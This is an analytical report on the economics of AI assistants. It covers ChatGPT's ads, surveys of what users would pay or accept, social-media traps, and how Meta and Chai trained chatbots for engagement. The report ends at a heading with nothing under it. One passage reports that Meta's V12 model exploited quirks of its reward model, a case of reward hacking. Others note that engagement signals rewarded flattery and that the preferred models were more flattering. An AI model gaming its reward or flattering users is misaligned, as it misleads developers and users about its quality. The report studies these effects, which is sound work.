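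OpenAI also has more ad space than it can sell. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that by November 2026 the company had signed deals with two advertising technology firms to fill it. While ad space goes unsold, longer conversations mostly add to the surplus, so OpenAI has little incentive to prolong them. That incentive will grow if advertisers fill the space.

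Newer ad formats could change the incentives in other ways. *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced visual ads that OpenAI now shows while users wait for an image to generate, which lets it sell some of their waiting time. OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, business-funded chatbots that users can talk to after clicking an ad, so the advertising lasts as long as the conversation.

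### Promises for and against advertising

Before the ads began, OpenAI published five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The first four were that advertising would serve its mission of wide access, ads would not influence answers, conversations would stay private from advertisers, and users would control their data and always have a way to avoid ads. The fifth includes the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." A columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought this pledge would be harder to keep than the others. It is certainly harder to check, because outsiders can see whether an ad is labelled but not which metrics OpenAI uses to decide whether to release a new version of the model.

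OpenAI has already loosened some of its advertising rules. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August OpenAI allowed some health and finance ads, and that it had changed its rules four times since March. In January, OpenAI had said that ads would not appear near conversations about health. The change doesn't in itself break that promise, because ads for health products can appear beside other conversations.

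Anthropic took the opposite position in *Claude is a space to think* and said its assistant, Claude, would remain free of ads. The post gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads can explore the causes, while one with ads also has to consider whether there is something to sell. Anthropic argues that even separate, labelled ads would create an incentive to increase how long people spend with the assistant and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It leaves open the possibility of changing this policy and promises to be open about its reasons if it does.

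When Anthropic made the same point in a Super Bowl commercial, Altman called it dishonest and said OpenAI would never run ads the way it depicted. According to PPC Land, he added that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than people used Claude in the whole United States, and he described Claude as an expensive product for rich people. Each company was defending its existing business. Altman is right that a ban on ads does little for someone who can't afford $20 a month, though Claude also has a free version. Anthropic's worry about return visits also applies to its own subscriptions, because it needs people to renew.

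### What users say they would accept

Two sets of experiments published in 2026 asked people to choose between pricing models. In June 2026 Zou showed 1,999 American users of AI assistants six pairs of imaginary plans and asked them to pick one plan or neither from each pair. The plans varied at random in price and in whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

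The analysis assumes that a plan's appeal is the sum of the points for its features, minus points for each dollar of its price. Dividing a feature's points by the points lost per dollar gives the feature's value in dollars. By this method, avoiding human review was worth $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers $6.46, and avoiding training $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24, while the value of avoiding sponsored answers hardly changed.

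The $6.46 is many times OpenAI's ad revenue per user, which suggests that ads could reduce the product's value to users by more than they bring in. There are several reasons to doubt this. Nobody in the experiment paid anything, and the estimates leave out the occasions when people chose neither plan. "Answers contain sponsored content" also sounds worse than the labelled ads ChatGPT shows underneath its answers. The average revenue includes countries where advertisers pay little or where there were no ads. Zou works for Profound, a company that helps brands monitor how AI assistants present them, so the topic is close to its business.

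Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026), in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, found people much more willing to accept ads. In their first experiment, 305 Americans imagined that ChatGPT was offering new plans. One group chose between a limited free plan and a $20 subscription, and 66% took the free plan. The other group could also choose a free plan with ads, and 70% chose it. Even among subscribers to AI products, 18 of the 33 who were offered the plan with ads chose it, while 14 of the 16 who weren't offered it chose the subscription.

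The researchers explain this as a compromise effect, a tendency to pick the middle option. But the free plan with ads also came with the latest model and full capabilities, while the free plan without ads had an older, restricted model. People may have just wanted the better model for free. The result doesn't show how they would respond if ads were added to a free plan they already had, as happened with ChatGPT.

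A second experiment, with 302 people, added a $10 plan with fewer ads. The 45 subscribers rated the ad-free subscription at 72 out of 100 and the free plan with ads at 40. Free users rated the plans with and without ads almost equally, at 54.5 and 53. The researchers conclude that a second plan with ads stops subscribers from downgrading, but that doesn't follow, because this experiment also asked for ratings instead of a choice and described the ads as appearing after every search.

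The other two experiments, both in Britain, used a mock-up of ChatGPT. In the first, whether an ad was text, an image or a still from a video made no difference to how 208 people rated their search. In the second, 228 people did three searches and had to watch ads of 6 or 30 seconds. When the ads delayed the results, people who saw the long ones rated the experience higher, at 2.46 against 2.16. The researchers call this rating "engagement" and suggest that companies consider longer ads. But the rating comes from a questionnaire about how absorbing, rewarding or frustrating the search was, and doesn't measure what people did. People who saw short ads before or after their searches, instead of in the middle, gave the highest rating, 2.85.

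### Character.AI's bankruptcy

When Character.AI raised money in March 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, it said its active users spent about two hours a day on the service. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The sale still needed a court's approval.

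The lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors can't explain the whole fall, because buyers in this kind of sale generally take a company's assets free of most claims against it. The winning bid is therefore closer than the company's value to what the service was worth without its past lawsuits. The bid still reflects some of the damage, because Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in late 2025, and any buyer has to consider the risk of new lawsuits and regulation. Bankruptcy sales also tend to fetch low prices because the seller can't wait.

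Other changes were unrelated to the lawsuits. Investors in 2023 were paying partly for the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and their work on new models. Google hired both men in August 2024 and paid to license the company's technology. The buyer in 2026 won mainly an app, its users and their data. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, and the company said the sale would exclude minors' accounts and data.

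Character.AI reported about 20 million monthly users in 2025. If it had kept them all, the bid would come to $1.60 per user, less than a fifth of one month's subscription. Two hours a day of free conversation cost money to supply, and high engagement couldn't make up for how little most users paid. The low bid therefore doesn't mean that users got little value from the service.

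## Consumer surplus: what users would need to be paid to give AI up

To estimate how much users would lose if a service such as Character.AI disappeared, economists ask them what they would pay for it, or how much they would need to be paid to give it up. Such surveys put the value of generative AI to American users at well over $100 billion a year. A minority of users account for most of that total, and experiments on social media give some reason to doubt the method.

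### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

Dana's willingness to pay (WTP) for her assistant was $15 a month. Her willingness to accept (WTA) is the least she would take to give it up. Her satisfaction is u(m, 1) when she has m dollars and the assistant, and u(m, 0) when she has the same money but no assistant. Her WTP satisfies u(m − WTP, 1) = u(m, 0), and her WTA satisfies u(m + WTA, 0) = u(m, 1).

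For a cheap product, standard theory predicts almost no difference between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA). Suppose Dana has $3,000 a month to spend, and her satisfaction from money rises with its logarithm, so that each extra dollar matters slightly less than the one before. If her WTP is $15, her WTA should be about $15.08. But the economists John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that WTA was about seven times WTP on average.

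One reason is that people tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Another is that Dana can't pay more than she has, while nothing limits what she can demand, and this matters most for things that money can't easily replace. Some people also ask for too much out of habit, as sellers do when haggling. So an estimate of surplus based on WTA will usually be higher than one based on WTP, even for the same people and product.

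*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) uses willingness to accept (WTA) because its respondents already had access to AI tools. WTA also accounts for subscription prices. If a $20 plan is worth $50 to a subscriber, $30 is enough to compensate her for giving it up, because she also saves the $20. That $30 is her consumer surplus. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives this as the reason for treating WTA as surplus. The reasoning holds only if people remember the saving when they answer.

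### How the Stanford surveys reach $172 billion

The researchers surveyed American users of generative AI in July 2025 and March 2026. They recruited through Prolific, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, and after cleaning the data they had 1,491 respondents in the first survey and 1,908 in the second. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month from the next morning for a sum of money. Each person saw only one offer, chosen at random by computer from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

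A single answer reveals little about how much a person would need to be paid, since someone who refuses $20 might want $21 or $2,000. But the researchers assigned the offers at random, so the share of people offered $20 who accepted is a fair estimate of the share of all respondents who would have. They then fitted a smooth curve to these shares, in which the chance that someone accepts an offer of p dollars is 1/(1 + e^(−(α + β ln p))). They chose α and β to match the answers as closely as possible. The median WTA is the offer at which the curve reaches 50%, or e^(−α/β).

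They calculated the mean by adding up the share of people who would still refuse at each dollar from $0 to $500. For example, if one user would accept $10 and another $300, both refuse offers below $10, which contributes $10. Only the second refuses offers between $10 and $300, so that range contributes half of $290, or $145. The total is $155, the average of $10 and $300.

A separate survey had found that 56% of adults used generative AI in late 2025. Applying that share to Americans aged 18 to 64 gives 115.3 million users. The last step was to multiply the monthly mean of $124.50 by the number of users and by 12, which gives about $172 billion a year.

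| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The paper gives two figures for the 2025 median, $3.39 in its table of results and $2.27 in its text. The median more than tripled in eight months if the first figure is correct, and grew fivefold if the second is. The median in a smaller survey of 502 people in December 2024 was $0.52.

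Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion came from higher valuations, $19 billion from new users, and $5 billion from the two together, because the new users also had the higher valuations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab estimated the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. All of the growth since March came from additional users, as individual valuations had fallen slightly.

Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate, by two of the researchers, of $97 billion for 2024. Collis shows that they calculated it by valuing AI at $98 a month per user for 82.3 million users. The July 2025 figure of $116 billion uses the same monthly value, so the increase comes entirely from a higher count of users.

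Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for 2025 and conclude that users get most of the benefit. The revenue figure comes from a mid-2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner, so actual revenue may have differed. The surplus is about twelve times as large, so the conclusion would hold even if the forecast were well off. But the comparison is between money people spent and money they said they would want in exchange for giving AI up.

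### Why the mean is so far above the median

In March 2026 the median user would have given up AI for a month for about the price of lunch, while the mean amount users required was $124.50, almost eleven times as much. The published mean and median are enough to work out the rest of the fitted curve, on which about 27% of users would give up AI for $1, 71% for $100 and 83% for $500. Roughly $85 of the mean comes from the part of the curve above $100, so the headline total mostly reflects the three in ten users who would refuse $100.

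Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of a high valuation. With other characteristics held constant, the median for regular users was $36.90 a month higher than for infrequent ones. Using AI for work added $9.10. Having a paid subscription added only $2.90, which makes sense if subscribers subtracted the fee they would save. Fifteen percent of the sample had used AI only once or twice and would lose little by giving it up.

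People who use AI more tend to value it more, which gives some support to companies that treat engagement as a sign of value. But getting Dana to send more messages wouldn't necessarily raise her surplus. Someone whose job suits AI will both use it often and want a lot of money to give it up, and so will someone who has come to depend on it.

### Weak points in the estimate

The $500 cap largely determines the mean because the fitted curve falls so slowly. The researchers call the cap conservative, since it counts someone who would want $2,000 as wanting $500. Extending the curve to $1,000, based on the same answers, would raise the mean to about $200 and the total to nearly $280 billion. With no cap, the mean would be infinite. The curve may also overstate how many people would refuse large amounts, since it implies that about 17% would refuse $500, compared with the 12% of respondents who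 did. The median has none of these problems, but multiplying it by the number of users doesn't give a total.

The survey choices were hypothetical, so no respondent lost access to anything or was paid. In 2001 the economists John List and Craig Gallet reviewed experiments that compared hypothetical with real choices, and found that people overstated their valuations about threefold in the hypothetical ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that any bias is probably similar in each survey, so the trend across surveys is more reliable than the dollar amounts themselves.

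An earlier study of Facebook used a firmer test, designed so that honest answers were in people's interest. Brynjolfsson (2025) reports a median WTA of $37.76 a month among almost 2,900 users in 2016 and 2017, more than three times the 2026 median for all AI tools combined. This difference doesn't establish that Facebook was worth more, because the methods and years differ and because someone who quits Facebook while their friends stay also loses touch with them.

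The sample may bias the estimate less than one might fear. People who join online survey panels are probably keener on technology than average, but 44% of these respondents used AI regularly, and Pew's figures imply that about half of American chatbot users use one daily. The estimate also excludes everyone over 64, which lowers the total.

For judging any particular product, it matters more that the question was about losing every AI tool at once. A ChatGPT user who could switch to Gemini the same day would need to be paid much less to give up ChatGPT alone. The $124.50 is the value of having some assistant, so it can't be attributed to any single company.

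### Dependence and the Facebook experiment

A smoker may want a large payment to go a month without cigarettes and still wish he had never started. Willingness to accept (WTA) compares life with a product to life just after losing it, and dependence makes life just after losing it worse. A programmer who has stopped writing code by hand would find a month without AI harder today than she would have in 2021. Part of her WTA therefore reflects the difficulty of stopping rather than a benefit of having started.

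In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues describe an experiment that helps to separate the two. They asked Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They then randomly selected some of the users who would accept less than $102 and paid them to do it.

The people who left Facebook for four weeks spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their well-being rose slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Afterwards, they kept using Facebook less than the comparison group, and they wanted less money to leave it again. The researchers suggest that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus.

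People's habit may have weakened, or they may have expected to miss Facebook more than they did. Either way, their first answers exaggerated the benefit. Their valuations did not fall to zero, however, so the experiment does not show that Facebook was worthless to them. It also excluded anyone who wanted $102 or more, who may have been the most dependent users.

The Stanford surveys of AI users did not include a period without AI, and it isn't obvious whether one would raise or lower the amount users ask for to give it up. A student might ask for less after finding that she can write good essays by herself, while a bookkeeper might ask for more after finding that her work takes twice as long as she remembered.

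### Product market traps

WTA can also mislead when a product harms people who don't use it. Suppose a student doesn't enjoy TikTok but would feel left out if she alone gave it up. She would want to be paid to quit, although she might be happiest if TikTok didn't exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "product market trap" for cases like this, where active users of a platform would prefer it not to exist.

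*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) tests for such traps in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, who knew that their answers could lead to real offers of money. Users first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then answered the same question assuming that other participating students at their university would also get offers to deactivate. Finally, they valued an arrangement in which all participating students, themselves included, would deactivate together.

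| Average value of four weeks of access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | $55 | $47 |
| User leaves, and some others do too | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone leaves together, users' valuation | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone leaves together, non-users included | −$43 | −$9 |

The negative amounts mean that students would pay to be rid of the platform. If a campus without TikTok is valued at zero, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to the average user, and being the only one to leave is worth $55 less, or −$79. A standard measure of consumer surplus records only the $55 difference and does not show that both values are below zero.

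Users' stated reasons fit this explanation. Among those who would have preferred a world without the platform, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. The students also valued a maps app, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without it.

Some of the answers are harder to reconcile. Sixty per cent of TikTok's users attached a negative value to it in the money questions, but only 33% said they would rather live in a world without it. For Instagram, 46% attached a negative value and 57% preferred a world without it. A group with strong feelings may therefore account for much of TikTok's average, or students may think differently about losing a platform on campus for four weeks than about a whole world without it. College students are also unusually likely to share a platform with everyone they know.

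Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues point out that a company in such a market can raise demand for its product by making non-users worse off, for instance by limiting what they can see without an account.

### Parents and AI for schoolwork

A general assistant answers Dana's questions equally well whether or not her friends use one, so the most obvious cause of the trap is missing. But schoolwork is partly competitive, and if a teacher grades students against each other, one student's use of AI can lower another's rank.

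Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) studied this pressure among parents of teenagers in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*. In the main experiment, 993 American parents stated the largest cash bonus they would give up to get their child a three-month premium AI plan worth $60. A computer then drew a random bonus. A parent who had said $25 would get the plan if the bonus was $10, and the cash if it was $40. The rules discouraged exaggeration, because a parent who said $50 instead might get the plan when she would rather have had $40. The researchers carried out the result for one participant in a hundred.

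Each parent gave four answers, one for each scenario in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers used AI. Average willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in other teenagers' use, or by about $11 (more than 60%) over the whole range.

The researchers also told a random half of the parents about a field experiment in which high school students who had used AI later scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when working without it. On average, these parents went from expecting AI to improve such skills to expecting it to harm them. Yet their WTP fell by only 36 cents, which was not statistically significant. They were more likely to favour a ban, with 57% preferring that no student could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

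The researchers also tested whether parents had instead reasoned that a tool so many teenagers use must be good. They told 674 other parents that either 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. The higher figure made no significant difference to parents' ratings of the AI product or their support for a ban, which counts against this explanation.

The result has some weaknesses. Only about half of the people recruited passed a question on how the bonus worked, so the parents who remained may not be typical. Each parent saw all four scenarios together, which may have suggested that their answers should differ. The follow-up experiments didn't measure willingness to pay. When the researchers asked parents who favoured a ban why they let their own child use AI, the most common reason was social pressure, but only about 20% mentioned it. In a second version of the experiment, which didn't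 mention AI's short-term benefits, the warning reduced demand somewhat more.

The parents' experiment also has no equivalent of the final TikTok question, in which users put a price on everyone leaving, so it doesn't show that the average user would pay to be rid of AI. It shows that other people's use raises demand for AI and that many parents would like a ban, although most parents in the group that heard no warning did not want one.

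The trap is most likely where people use AI to compete, as in graded coursework, job applications or bidding for freelance work. Some of the $124.50 may reflect fear of falling behind in these settings, because the Stanford question asked each person to imagine giving up AI while others kept it. Most uses of ChatGPT look more like maps, because one person's use, such as getting clear instructions for fixing a tap, doesn't leave others worse off.

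### Bids for better answers

The estimates so far are for the value of AI as a whole. A company deciding how to improve a model needs to know whether users would pay more for a better version, and two experiments used bids to find out.

Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, showed 117 Americans unlabelled answers from four leading models. The models had been asked to explain an economic concept, draft an email to a manager and help choose between two long trips. Participants rated the writing, chose a model and bid up to $15 for access to it. The average bid was $6.70. Each extra point of perceived beauty on a seven-point scale was associated with a bid 52 cents higher, but this was not statistically significant.

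The data are too thin to support Karim's conclusion that people now expect good style and won't pay extra for it. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from about −$0.76 to $1.79 a point, and the top of that range is more than a quarter of the average bid. Ratings of clarity, tone and conciseness didn't predict the bids either, and it is hard to believe that nobody would pay for clarity. Each person made only one bid, for a model they had already picked as the best, and the experiment never carried out the purchases. Differences in income and in how seriously people took the task could easily have hidden an effect.

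*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) got a clearer result by having each person value several models. Its 530 participants, from 52 countries, had rated AI responses two years earlier. The researchers used those ratings to train two versions of Llama, Meta's open model, one on everyone's preferences together and one that also adapted to each individual. Participants talked to both versions, to the original model and to one that had a description of the user in its instructions, without knowing which was which. They then said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10.

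On average they bid 43 cents a week more for the individually adapted model than for the original, and 33 cents more for the one trained on everyone's preferences. They bid 22 cents less for the model with the written description. These differences are small but statistically clear. Most of the gain seems to have come from training on human preferences in general, since individual adaptation added only 10 cents, and that difference is less certain.

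The bids were again hypothetical, and people made them just after rating the same conversations, so it isn't surprising that a person's highest bid and highest rating went to the same model 72% of the time. Bids like these may measure little more than ratings do, and they will share any flaws that ratings have. The preferred models were also more flattering and wrote longer answers.

Kirk and colleagues also recorded which model each person spoke to first and how much they wrote to it. These measures of engagement matched people's explicit judgements of their favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time. With four models, chance alone would produce a match about 25% of the time. Use within a single session was therefore a poor predictor of which model people said they would pay for.

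### Time saved at home

Researchers can also look for the benefit in how people spend their time once they have AI. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used home-computer browsing records from more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. They sorted websites into productive sites, such as education, job hunting and shopping, and leisure sites, such as games and social media.

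Comparing households that use ChatGPT with those that don't would be misleading. Someone who has just lost her job, for example, may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and spend more time on job sites, without one causing the other. The researchers therefore used browsing data from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to identify households that already spent a lot of time on sites that do things ChatGPT can now do, such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet. These households were later more likely to adopt ChatGPT. The researchers compared them with other households of similar age and income in the same area.

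The researchers estimate that adopting ChatGPT greatly increased leisure browsing, while time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, stayed the same. In the half-hours when people used ChatGPT, about 80% of their browsing was on productive sites, so they were probably not using it mainly for fun. The researchers infer that people finished their tasks faster and spent the time they saved on leisure.

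To put a number on this, they used the effect of rainy weather to estimate how households normally divide extra time online. More time online usually means more productive browsing and more leisure browsing. After ChatGPT, only leisure browsing grew. In their model, the difference comes from greater efficiency, with households getting 76% to 176% more done per hour of productive browsing.

The size of the effect is doubtful. Taken literally, the estimate means that leisure browsing rose to about four and a half times its previous level. But it is based on much smaller differences, since a typical step up in 2021 exposure went with a 2.5-percentage-point higher chance of having used ChatGPT and about 4% more leisure browsing. The method attributes the whole 4% to those few extra adopters, so it would magnify any other effect of 2021 habits on later leisure about fortyfold. The groups showed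 no such difference in the year before ChatGPT's release, which is reassuring. The records also omit phones, where people do much of their browsing, and end in 2024, when models were far weaker.

These gains are hard to reconcile with the survey answers. If a household spends ten hours a month on productive tasks online and AI doubles its efficiency, it saves five hours. Even at $10 an hour, that time would be worth $50 a month, more than four times the median WTA in 2026. Perhaps the browsing estimate is too high, or the typical user gains much less than the average adopter, or people underrate the time they save when they price it in a survey. To the extent that the gain is real, part of an assistant's value is in the hours people spend away from it, which a count of messages or minutes would not include.

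## Engagement: how it is measured and how it is raised

People can create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind these characters so that people would use it more. The team built 15 versions between early 2024 and spring 2025. The paper includes engagement formulas and failed releases, which companies seldom publish.

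### Breadth and depth

Meta's team measures engagement in two ways. Breadth captures how regularly people use the product. For each user i and each day d of a test, Y(i,d) is 1 if the person used the product that day and 0 otherwise. With n users and D days,

breadth = (1/n) × Σᵢ [(1/D) × Σ_d Y(i,d)]

Breadth is the average share of days on which users were active. If one person chats every day for a week, another chats on two days and a third never chats, breadth is (7/7 + 2/7 + 0/7)/3, or about 0.43. The length of each day's chat doesn't affect it.

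Depth measures how much people use the product once they are there. S(i) is the number of messages user i sends during the test, and A(i) is 1 if S(i) is above zero and 0 otherwise.

depth = Σᵢ S(i) / Σᵢ A(i)

Depth is the average number of messages per person among people who sent at least one. Because it leaves out everyone else, it can rise when people stop using the product. Suppose 50 people send 10 messages each in a week and another 50 send 2 each. The total is 600 messages, and depth is 6. If the 50 light users leave, the total falls to 500 messages, but depth rises to 10.

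A drop in breadth would usually warn of the loss. If the heavy users chat on five days a week and the light users on one, breadth falls from 0.43 to 0.36 when the light users leave. But if the heavy users also start to spread their 10 messages over six days instead of five, breadth returns to 0.43 and depth stays at 10. A product manager would then see breadth unchanged and depth up by two-thirds, although half the users had left and total messages had fallen by a sixth.

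A/B tests don't remove this problem, because a new model can change who stays active, and depth is measured only among active users. Multiplying depth by the share of assigned people who sent anything would give messages per person assigned, which can be compared fairly because the assignment is random. Nie and colleagues don't publish that share. They report each measure as a percentage lift, calculated as 100 × (new version ÷ current version − 1).

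### One training cycle

Developers can't train a model directly on breadth or depth, because training needs a score for each reply. A count of messages over a week doesn't show which reply made someone come back. Meta's team therefore used substitute measures that can score a single reply, then checked whether engagement had risen.

Each cycle starts with real conversations. Software discards any that fail privacy and safety checks and removes near-duplicates. The team then adjusts the mix so that, for example, opening exchanges make up at least 10% of the sample and no character supplies more than 3%.

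Annotators read a character's description and the conversation so far, then rank two replies by how engaging they are. In some sessions, they chat with the character and rank its replies as they go. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies.

A reward model learns to predict these rankings. It gets about 75% of them right for finished conversations and 65% for live ones, compared with 50% for random guessing. Successive reward models were right only 50% to 55% of the time on live-conversation rankings collected after their training, which is one reason the team had to keep collecting rankings. Perfect accuracy was also impossible because annotators disagreed about what was engaging.

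Smaller models predict what users will do. The team tried five such signals, including "love" reactions and written feedback, and kept two: whether the user sends another message within ten minutes and whether the user gives a thumbs-up. Both signals had faults. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question before it, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Thumbs-ups also clustered at the end of conversations, where thanks and compliments are common, so the predictor could reward flattery. For these reasons the team didn't use either signal as a direct target in the last stage of training.

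The next step is rejection sampling, in which the team has a model write several replies to the same message and keeps the best one only if it scores above a threshold. Suppose a user tells a pirate character, "I had a bad day," and four candidate replies score 0.2, 1.1, 1.9 and 0.7. If the threshold is 1.5, the third reply joins the training data. The user signals help to rank the candidates. The chat model then learns to imitate the chosen replies, along with other examples that teach safety and general skills.

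In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model again writes several replies, and training makes the better ones more likely. The method Meta settled on compares each reply's score with those of the others in its group. The average of the four scores above is just under 1, so training would push the model towards the third reply and away from the first. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from earlier versions. Using recent conversations instead of ones from older versions of the model raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

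Training rewards the model only for its next reply, not for an hour-long conversation as such. Any habit of prolonging chats would therefore have to come from what annotators found engaging in a single reply, or from the continuation signal.

Finally, the team runs an A/B test for seven days. Typically 10% of users get the new version and another 10% keep the current one.

### What eight releases achieved

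Meta launched the characters widely in July 2024 and then released eight more versions. The last column of the table gives the share of users' conversations in which the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the previous version's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model favours new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8, August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% |
| V9, September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% |
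| V10, September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
| V11, October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
| V12, November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% |
| V13, January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% |
| V14, February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% |
| V15, March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% |

Six of the eight versions raised both the breadth and the depth of engagement. V8 did not raise breadth, and V12 did not raise depth. Nie and colleagues say that seven versions raised engagement, which is true of each measure separately. Four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14) raised both measures by more than the margin of error. The largest gains were 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

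If all these changes lasted and built on one another, breadth would have risen by about 21% over the eight releases and depth by about 74%. A seven-day test can't show whether they lasted. People may try a new version out of curiosity and lose interest in the second week, or they may grow more attached over several months.

V12 shows what can go wrong with a substitute measure. The reward model scored V12's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of users' conversations, the highest figure for any release, yet depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. In conversations that Meta's own staff and contractors had held with the model, V12's replies scored higher only 43.7% of the time. The team concluded that V12 had learned to exploit quirks of the reward model, a problem known as overfitting or reward hacking. The failure was small, as the fall in depth only just exceeded the margin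 of error, but the team would have considered V12 their best version if they had relied on the reward model alone.

They responded with a rule that the reward model should favour a new version in less than 65% of conversations, ideally about 60%. They write that later versions kept to this limit, but V14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. V11 was also over 65% and did well. The wide gap between V12's scores on users' and staff's conversations looks like a better warning sign than the high score itself, although one failed release is weak evidence.

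### What the gains consisted of

Some of the extra use probably came from a better product. Between V13 and V14, the share of replies in the user's own language rose from 58% to 92% for Spanish, and from 45% to 90% for Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. V14 also had the largest gain in breadth, possibly because people have little reason to return to a character that answers in the wrong language. The model also became better at staying in character. In tests where staff mildly provoked it, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8.

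Pictures also raised engagement. In V9, users could ask a character for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7%. In V10, the model began sending pictures unasked when it predicted that they would liven up the conversation. Breadth rose by a further 2.1%, which the team attributes mainly to this change. Some users probably enjoyed the pictures, but others may have replied just because something new had appeared on the screen, and breadth counts both groups as active.

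Nie and colleagues do not report asking users how much they wanted to chat, whether they were glad of the time they had spent, or how they felt after a week or a month. The introduction names well-being as one purpose of these conversations, but the paper reports no measure of it. The team did track "positive sentiment", which rose from 47% to 63% between V1 and V8, but this measured the tone of the model's replies rather than users' mood. Annotators' rankings are closer to a stated preference, but annotators judged how engaging a reply was, usually in someone else's conversation. Thumbs-ups and written comments do come from users, but each concerns a single reply. None of these measures can show whether the average user was better off with V15 than with V8.

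### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, published a simpler version of this approach three years earlier. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used people's behaviour in the app, instead of annotators, to train a small reward model. It predicted whether a user would carry on after a reply, whether the user would press the button asking for a different one, or both. For each message a user wrote, the chatbot drafted several replies, four in most of the tests, and showed the highest-scoring one.

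The researchers measured conversation length as the average number of messages a user sent per session. They measured retention as the share of new users who were active 30 days after their first conversation. The table compares chatbots that used one of three reward models with a chatbot that used none.

| The reward model favours replies after which the user | Conversation length | Retention after 30 days |
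|---|---|---|
| Carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Carries on and doesn't ask for a different reply | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 100 of every 1,000 new users had stayed without a reward model, about 130 would have stayed with the best version. The margin of error for retention was about 4.5 percentage points.

Training a chatbot to prolong conversations made them longer, but training it to avoid replies that users rejected improved retention about twice as much while adding very little to length. A user may send another message because the last reply was delightful, or because it was confusing and needs correcting. Pressing the retry button is a clearer sign that something was wrong. Conversation length is therefore a poor way to judge a chatbot if the company wants users to come back next month.

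Chai also found that engagement falls when a product becomes more annoying to use, so engagement does reflect things that users plainly care about. Adding one second of delay to each reply shortened conversations by about 3%, and adding two seconds shortened them by about 6%.

The models of 2023 were weak by current standards, and Chai's chatbot ran on one with only six billion parameters. A more lasting difference between Chai and Meta is which evidence of quality they trusted, though neither asked users whether they wanted longer conversations. Chai treated users' behaviour as the best available evidence, while Meta, with far more data, found such signals too easy to exploit and relied mainly on annotators.

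### Offers that tease the next answer

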